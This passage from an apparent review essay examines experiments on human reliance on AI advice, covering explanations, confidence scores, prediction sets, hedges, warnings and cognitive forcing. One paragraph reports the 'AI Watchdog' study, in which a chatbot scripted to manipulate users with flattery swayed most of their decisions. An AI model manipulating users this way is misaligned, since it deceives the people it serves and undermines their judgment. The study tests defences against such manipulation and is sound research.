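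Step-by-step reasoning produced a more encouraging result among 101 American radiologists. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with images. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted when the explanation was also wrong |
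| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with brief reasons | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support that explanation, since radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with an answer alone. They may instead have become more willing to accept correct ones.

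GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, diagnosing 80% of the cases correctly compared with 75% when it gave only an answer. The radiologists' advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong. That comparison left out many informative cases, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

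Doctors use ranked lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, so it is surprising that radiologists given such a list followed GPT-4's first choice in most of the cases where it was wrong. It is unclear how much of this was due to the list itself, because the cases that GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, but listing alternatives did not reliably make people consider them.

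### Evidence that people can open

If people need something they can check, the obvious remedy is to show them the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people and an AI that judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. For each of eight claims, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half the claims.

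One group also saw written reasons for the verdict. A second saw written reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third saw no real explanation.

| Written explanation | Opened all the evidence | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |
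| None | 83% | 73% | 36% |

Reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. All three made good decisions, meaning they followed a correct verdict or rejected a wrong one, between 68% and 70% of the time. The main difference was that people given written reasons more often left at least one document unopened.

Relying on the written reasons instead of the evidence may have saved people time without doing harm, if the reasons were fair summaries. It could be dangerous where a summary leaves out an important sentence. People who reported more trust in the AI used the written reasons more and the evidence less, so those most likely to defer to it may be the least likely to open the documents.

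Some earlier explanations had increased over-reliance, but Warren and colleagues' written reasons did not, and they think this is because participants had access to the evidence. They may be right, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't confirm it. It does provide good evidence that convenience matters. In earlier studies with links to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Here, the documents were a click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while only three people opened none. The cost-of-checking model predicts this, although participants may also have been more diligent because they knew they were in a study about assessing claims.

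*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament whose players had more expertise and more reason to care about the answer. The 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then made a final choice. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards, while an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

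Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. In one game, one AI agreed with a team's first guess with 95% confidence, while another disagreed with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second AI's citation because it drew on the wording of the question, and the team switched to the right answer.

Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, and they warn that an AI may give better explanations when it is more confident or the question is easier. Explanations also seem to have prompted few of the revisions. An observer who coded the teams' discussions attributed 4.4% of revised answers to an explanation and 54.8% to agreement among the AIs.

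The players also tended to choose explanations that looked well supported because they contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked highly both as a sign of a correct answer and as a reason for choosing it. Some of Warren's participants similarly treated documents with statistics as more credible, although they did not know who had written the documents.

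The quiz tournament and the maze experiments both support using explanations that users can compare with the problem in front of them. The maze experiments are much stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the tournament is closer to real work. Bansal's results conflict with Warren's on whether written reasons make people accept more wrong answers. Easy access to evidence could explain the difference. So could the choices on offer, since Warren's participants could decline a verdict without having to supply a better answer. An experiment that gave some people the documents and others only the written reasons could help settle the question.

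Evidence selected by an AI isn't independent of the AI's recommendation, even if a reviewer can check it. Suppose an insurer's software recommends ending a patient's nursing care and cites a note that she walked 50 metres unaided on Tuesday. The reviewer opens the note and confirms that the quotation is accurate, but won't learn that the patient fell on Wednesday without reading the rest of the file.

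## Experiments on confidence displays and warnings

A reviewer who can't read every file in full needs to know which recommendations deserve a closer look. Software that reads chest X-rays could help her with:

- a score for the single case, such as "pneumonia, 80%"
- a set of possible answers, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", which grows when the case is less clear
- hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia"
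- a general warning on every report, such as "this software misses one pneumonia in ten"

A confidence score may be miscalibrated, and a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is most likely. Readers may take hedged wording to express more or less doubt than the model's figures support. A general warning doesn't identify which X-rays the software has misread. Even with a perfect signal, a reviewer who learns that a recommendation is probably wrong still has to find a better answer.

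### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the workers saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and roughly how likely people who shared each fact were to have a high income. They made a guess and then chose between it and an AI's prediction. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

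The confidence scores were well calibrated. Without them, the workers took the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With them, the workers took it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

The experiment had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a small gain. Another reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that people also found the AI's low-confidence cases hard. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so a worker who rightly doubted a prediction usually had no better answer to replace it with.

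Some invented figures with the same averages illustrate this. Suppose the AI has low confidence on half the cases and gets 55% of them right, and has high confidence on the other half and gets 95% right. One person struggles with the low-confidence cases, and another struggles with different ones. Both keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is low and take the AI's answer when it is high.

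| Person | Right alone, AI unsure | Right alone, AI confident | Right alone, all cases | Right when using the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same hard cases as the AI | 52% | 78% | 65% | 73.5% |
| Different hard cases | 75% | 55% | 65% | 85% |

Accepting every prediction would give 75%, so the first person would do slightly better by ignoring the score, while the second gains ten points by using it.

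Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by training it without the most informative fact, marital status, and telling the workers it was missing. These workers did not take the AI's predictions significantly less often. That was reasonable, since omitting marital status had lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%. A reviewer who has information that the software lacks may still have little to add if the software can infer most of it from the rest of the file.

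*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while reflecting on their own confidence made little difference. Both results could be correct, because confidence scores should help more on tasks where people can do well on cases that are difficult for the AI.

### When the scores are wrong

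Zhang's confidence scores matched the AI's accuracy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that even scores like these can mislead a rational user, but many real systems are overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this overconfidence.

In one experiment, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. They decided whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. They did this 50 times. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out what the confidence scores meant. The AI was counted as right half the time.

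| Confidence display | Accuracy in first ten trials | Accuracy in last ten trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident version, answers shown with about 75% confidence were right about half the time. Participants initially accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted 19%, about the same as the group with the standard display.

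Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the confidence on the screen and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. The average starting values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so a typical new user would treat a displayed 50% as about 65% and a displayed 10% as about 29%. New users therefore trusted the AI too much when its score was low. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how far the result differed from what the person expected, and w shifts more when the score was far from 50%.

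The reversed display was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each other group. These participants had mostly stopped responding to the score but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

People can apparently correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low, but the participants saw about 25 AI errors in roughly nine minutes. A reviewer whose software is wrong in 5% of cases would need about 500 cases to see that many errors, and would have to find out how each case turned out. Each participant also faced one consistent distortion. A tool that is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults would be harder to learn.

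Confidence scores can also distort people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence tends to move towards the confidence the AI displays. Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of cases like this one but believes she is right on 70%. If the software shows 90%, she may drift up to 80% and become more overconfident, even if the software's figure is accurate. If it shows 50%, she may drift down to 60%, which would improve her calibration. This matters because a reviewer choosing between her own answer and the tool's needs to judge how reliable each is.

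Comparing the confidence scores of two AIs is even riskier. In the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer. Players seldom gave confidence as their reason for revising an answer, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The scores came from 16 systems built by different people, so 90% from one may not have meant the same as 90% from another.

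### Sets of possible answers

Software can also express doubt by offering several answers. A method called conformal prediction chooses how many to offer, so that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. In its simplest version, developers take a number of past cases with known answers and record, for each one,

s = 1 − the probability the AI gave to the right answer

A high s means the AI did badly on the case. The threshold q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the s values from n past cases are sorted from lowest to highest, where α is the allowed error rate. The set for a new case contains every answer for which 1 minus the AI's probability is below q.

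With 99 past cases and an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis to which the AI gives a probability above 15%. A patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for chronic lung disease gets a set containing pneumonia and heart failure, while a patient with 95% for pneumonia gets a set containing only pneumonia.

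Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such sets in a preregistered randomised trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets held only 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average. People who saw conformal sets were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than people who always saw three answers.

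Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty expressed by a set's size. That is plausible, but a set with one answer is also a recommendation. People who saw three answers got no ranking or probabilities, so they did not learn which one the AI favoured. The AI's top answer was right 67% to 91% of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from one-answer sets revealing it. The trial did not compare the sets with a single answer shown alongside a confidence score, although most designers have to choose between these two displays.

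It is also unclear how a reviewer should use a set with several members. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which members are more credible. A rational person can combine a calibrated probability with what she already believes, but the set "pneumonia or heart failure" could mean 50% each or 80% and 16%. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hide poor results for a group such as children, just as an overall accuracy figure can.

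### Hedged wording

Chatbots usually answer in prose, so readers have to judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's", 88% that began "I'm sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

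The gap between the weakest and strongest phrases is very large, but the smaller differences mean little. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, though most English speakers would struggle to tell it from "fairly sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, few enough for chance to produce a gap of that size. The drop to 4% could also lead to under-reliance, because an answer that a model is unsure of may still be right half the time.

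In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in AI answers by giving 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In two of those groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

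| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, the figures imply very roughly that people accepted nearly all the right answers with or without first-person hedges, but accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones without hedges and half with first-person hedges.

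The hedges had this effect even though Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so they carried no information. In the first-person group, people were right 75.7% of the time when the answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. They also led some people to check other sources. Participants in this group reported searching the internet for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

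General caution helps when an AI is no better than a coin toss. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would have slowed people down and might have led them to reject good answers. The group that did best had no AI. People in that group searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. For these questions, the AI's answers mostly replaced internet searches, which were a better source of information.

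Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, so a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may have a commercial reason to leave the hedges out.

### What models know and what readers think they know

A hedge is useful only if it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong, so the model needs some internal sign of which answers those are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three older language models' internal confidence with the impressions of people who read their answers. The internal confidence came from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, which ordinary users don't see.

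The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence ranked the pair correctly 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that their prose did not convey. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

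Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking a chatbot for more detail may therefore have the same effect on a reviewer.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They showed people all three versions on different questions and analysed the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished more accurately between right and wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When people overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in Zhang's experiment, people knew better when to doubt the AI but did not know enough to correct it.

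The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer models still have trouble identifying their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed measurements for realistic factual questions and found that, in most cases, models' confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. A model that is right 75% of the time and shows 75% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for finding the errors. According to the same paper, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by having it withhold answers when unsure would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

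Developers make very different choices about this trade-off. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

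Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 24 of the others wrongly and declines 16, so 71% of the answers it gives are right. The second answers only two wrongly and declines 38, so about 97% of its answers are right. An unhedged answer is therefore much better evidence when it comes from the second model. A reviewer who had learned to trust that model would rely far too heavily on the first if her employer switched models without telling her.

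A low guessing rate doesn't make a model better overall, because a model can lower it by declining questions it would have answered correctly. But when a confident error would have serious consequences, a refusal has an advantage over an answer shown with a low confidence score, because the reviewer has no answer to accept.

### General warnings about the tool

The Loomis ruling requires the same cautions for every defendant. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested them on 878 American lay people with jury experience. Participants judged fifty past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

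According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Warnings in plain language that added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate produced essentially the same results. The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the machine's prediction before making any decision.

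A warning can change a participant's risk estimate without changing her decision, because a bail decision is a yes or a no. Suppose she would detain anyone with more than a 50% risk of reoffending. If a warning lowers her estimate from 75% to 65%, she has taken it seriously but still detains the defendant. Only defendants close to her threshold would benefit. Judges could therefore honestly tell a court that they had taken the cautions into account, even if they would have made every decision the same way without them.

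Giving participants feedback and paying them for accuracy had a small and statistically weak effect. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača added strong graphical warnings, participants became significantly less likely to follow the advice. This change was for the worse, because they followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth.

One possible reason is that people who become suspicious of a tool go back to their own first opinion, and so reject even the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

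There may also have been little over-reliance for the warnings to reduce. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked lay people to predict reoffending in fifty cases from Broward County before and after seeing a program's prediction. The program's advice changed their answers only slightly, mostly towards predicting that defendants would not reoffend. Neither telling participants the true outcome after each case nor paying them for accuracy made them more likely to follow the advice, but paying them to follow it did. An employer's rewards for agreeing with a tool may therefore influence staff more than any notice about its accuracy.

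Every prediction in that experiment came with a notice that the program was right for 68% of defendants. The program predicted that 18 of the fifty defendants would reoffend, and 24 did. Three-quarters of its errors were people it had wrongly predicted would not reoffend. It must therefore have made 12 errors and been right in 76% of these cases. The 68% figure was correct for the program in general but understated its accuracy on the cases the participants saw.

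In a separate experiment, 225 online workers predicted whether defendants from Broward County would reoffend. They were right 54.2% of the time without a COMPAS score, 51.0% with the defendant's real score, and 53.5% with a Loomis-style disclaimer under the score. None of these differences was significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. The disclaimer was a single sentence about possible bias against minority offenders, so this was a weaker test of the court's remedy than Engel and Grgić-Hlača's. Still, neither experiment found that a warning made people more accurate.

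In a follow-up to the disclaimer experiment, the scores themselves had a large influence on participants' estimates. The researchers raised each COMPAS score by up to three points for one group and lowered it by up to three for another. The first group rated the same defendants' risk at 5.96 out of ten on average, and the second at 3.88. These participants saw the score before giving any estimate, while Grgić-Hlača's had already committed to an answer before seeing the program's prediction. That may be why the scores influenced them so much more than the predictions influenced Grgić-Hlača's participants, although participants in the two experiments also gave different kinds of answer.

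None of these participants was a judge. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people because judges differ in their caseloads, local attitudes to detention and experience with risk tools, which could obscure the effect of the advice. This choice makes the groups easier to compare but the results harder to apply in court. A judge may understand the cautions better than a juror would, and can ask lawyers about a doubtful score. She may also have read the same five cautions in hundreds of presentence reports and stopped noticing them.

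## Experiments on when and how advice is given

An organisation can change the decision process instead of giving users explanations, confidence scores or warnings to read. For example, it can make reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation, or show the recommendation only when it is likely to help. Interface steps that make users think before they accept advice are called cognitive forcing.

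### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

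The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing steps because their effects did not differ significantly. The last row is a rough estimate calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
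| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Participants followed 64% of the wrong AI suggestions when they saw them immediately and 48% when they saw them after a cognitive forcing step. On the questions with wrong suggestions, participants with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing also led participants to reject some correct suggestions. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. These results support that claim for wrong advice, but not for decisions overall.

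Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a change in how much extra time and effort thinking takes. The 30-second wait fits this interpretation well, because the user has to wait whether or not she thinks about the meal, so thinking during the wait adds no time.

Participants rated the systems with forcing as more complex, at 2.95 out of five compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking, whose acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. But they liked it less than seeing the suggestion immediately. A hospital that chose software by asking staff which version they preferred could easily pick the one that led to more over-reliance.

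*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists took longer and performed only slightly better when they read a scan before seeing the software's result than when they saw both together.

Other experiments made people answer questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, only the "what if" group over-relied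 significantly more than the assumptions group. The difference between the assumptions group and the group that did neither exercise was not significant. In an analysis adjusted for the task and differences between participants, the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group that did neither. The evidence that either exercise helped is therefore weak.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance with flattery. Participants went along with the chatbot in 71.7% of decisions when they had no protection, and in 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Making people write a reply to the warning had no detectable benefit over no protection. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also measured only decisions in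 which the chatbot was manipulating people, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have put them off good advice.

### First confidence and different kinds of support

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how seeing an AI's answer affects a person's first answer. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a short text from a language model. Each time, they rated their confidence from one to five.

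The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

Students who were less confident in their first answer were much more likely to switch to the AI's. In the 206 trials where the two answers conflicted, students switched about 82% of the time when their confidence was one and 36% of the time when it was five. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, after the researchers accounted for whether the student and the AI were right.

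This suggests that answering first protects people mainly when they are sure of their answer. A reviewer who types a quick guess to get past the screen may abandon the guess as soon as the AI disagrees. But confidence can also make people reject good advice, and these students were fairly confident on average even though only 37% of their answers were right.

Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments without the first-answer stage to test which kind of support works best. In one, 100 students solved ten difficult puzzles of the same type. In the other, 80 students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

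| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles: answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions: answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
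| Law questions: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. All four kinds of AI support, including the AI's answer by itself, at least doubled their accuracy, and none was significantly better than another. On the law questions, AI-written explanations gave the best results whether the AI was right or wrong, and they were the only support that raised students' accuracy above the AI's own 60%. Students rated the probabilities clearest on the puzzles and the AI-written explanations clearest on the law questions.

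Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to use with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. The prompt may also have helped, because it asked the model to comment on all four answers, which would let students compare the reasons for each. The model's probabilities were less useful on the law questions because they were often very high for wrong answers.

These findings are preliminary because each group had only 20 students and the two tasks used different models. For the law questions, the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors. This is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery was significant. The result also conflicts with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly improve scores on questions from the same kind of test.

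### Advice only when it is likely to help

Software can also select which cases to give advice on. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 defendants. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own. For another group, a second program took the case and both estimates as input, and showed the algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate than the worker's. This second program was trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

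The program showed advice for 37% of estimates. Noti and Chen's figures imply that about two-thirds of this advice was better than the worker's own estimate, compared with 42% in the group that always saw advice. The program also withheld about a third of the advice that would have helped.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, workers scored 0.560 without advice, 0.578 with constant advice and 0.622 with selective advice, while the algorithm scored about 0.60. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, selective advice was only slightly better than constant advice (0.781 compared with 0.770), and the algorithm scored higher than workers did with either.

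Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as high risk. In a group of 1,000 defendants, of whom 326 would violate their terms, their error rates imply the following:

| | Constant advice | Selective advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 256 | 154 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 136 | 168 |

Selective advice would spare 102 people a wrong high-risk rating but miss 31 more who went on to violate the terms of their release. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs detaining someone needlessly against releasing someone who violates them.

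Workers adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 73.5% of the time when it gave advice selectively, compared with 30.5% when it gave advice constantly. This may be partly because people take rare advice more seriously. In a group that received advice at random times, workers who saw less of it tended to follow it more. Greater trust in rare advice helps when the algorithm chooses well when to advise, but it also makes people more likely to accept any bad advice it gives.

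Constant advice influenced even the estimates that workers made before seeing it. Workers without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. With selective advice, the share was 11.0%. The algorithm never predicted zero, and workers who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves. A reviewer who answers before seeing the software's advice may therefore become less independent over time, as she learns to predict it.

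Noti and Chen did not let workers revise an estimate when no advice appeared, so they could not test whether people would misread the lack of advice. In a hospital, a doctor might take a blank screen as a sign that nothing is wrong. Selective advice should take little extra time once the reviewer has given an answer, but training the software requires records of people's unaided judgments.

### Evidence without a recommendation

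In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user chooses which to explore and asks to see the evidence for and against each. A doctor could examine the evidence for pneumonia and then for heart failure without learning which one the software rates as more likely.

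Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested a version of this with 302 people who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly a feature x supports an answer h with the formula

weight of evidence = log(P(x | h) / P(x | not h))

For example, if 60% of low-priced houses and 20% of other houses are old, learning that a house is old triples the odds that its price is low, so the weight is log 3. A positive weight is evidence for an answer, and a negative weight is evidence against it.

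The model was wrong about half the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its answer and the evidence on that answer | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The evidence on its answer, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| The evidence on all three prices, with no answer | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

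Showing people the evidence on all three prices greatly reduced how often they accepted wrong answers. It also reduced how often they accepted right ones, but by less, and it took no more time. When people saw evidence on only one price and the answer was hidden, they rejected far more right answers, so being able to compare the options seems to matter.

A second test was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 375 people estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. People who saw only the AI's recommendation had the best average score, and people who could click to see the evidence for and against had the worst, though chance could explain the differences. The second group also took longer, 52 seconds per decision compared with 41. Most of them opened the evidence every time, but they usually opened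 both sides within seconds, which suggests they were not exploring one option at a time as Miller intended.

The two results are compatible. When a model is wrong half the time, as in the house-price experiment, people gain a lot by relying on it less. The income model was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample, so hiding its recommendation deprived participants of useful advice.

### Training and accountability

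An organisation can also try to change how reviewers behave, for example by letting them see a tool fail during training. Users in the spacecraft experiments who had seen this happen tended to check more. This helps only if they do not also start rejecting too much of the tool's good advice.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested a written warning and a reminder of responsibility on 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. One group read a warning that such systems make errors and an instruction to check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions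 about their reasoning. A control group read neither message.

In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They chose 4.39 of the five best applicants, compared with 4.10. In the second task they chose 4.39, compared with 4.46. Neither difference in choices was significant, so any wrong acceptances they avoided did not lead to clearly better choices. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of five compared with 3.72, so page views and self-ratings alone would have made the warning look effective.

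The warning may have had little room to help, since the control group already chose more than four of the five best applicants. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, but this could be because careful people do both.

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on checking or on the quality of their choices. Accountability led people to check more and decide better in an earlier flight-simulator experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite, but it had no significant effect in the experiment on pilots by Mosier and colleagues. Kupfer and colleagues point to research suggesting that people perform better when they are accountable for how they decide than for how the decision turns out. Participants in experiments also expect someone to evaluate them, so even a control group may feel accountable.

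### Whether friction only trades one error for another

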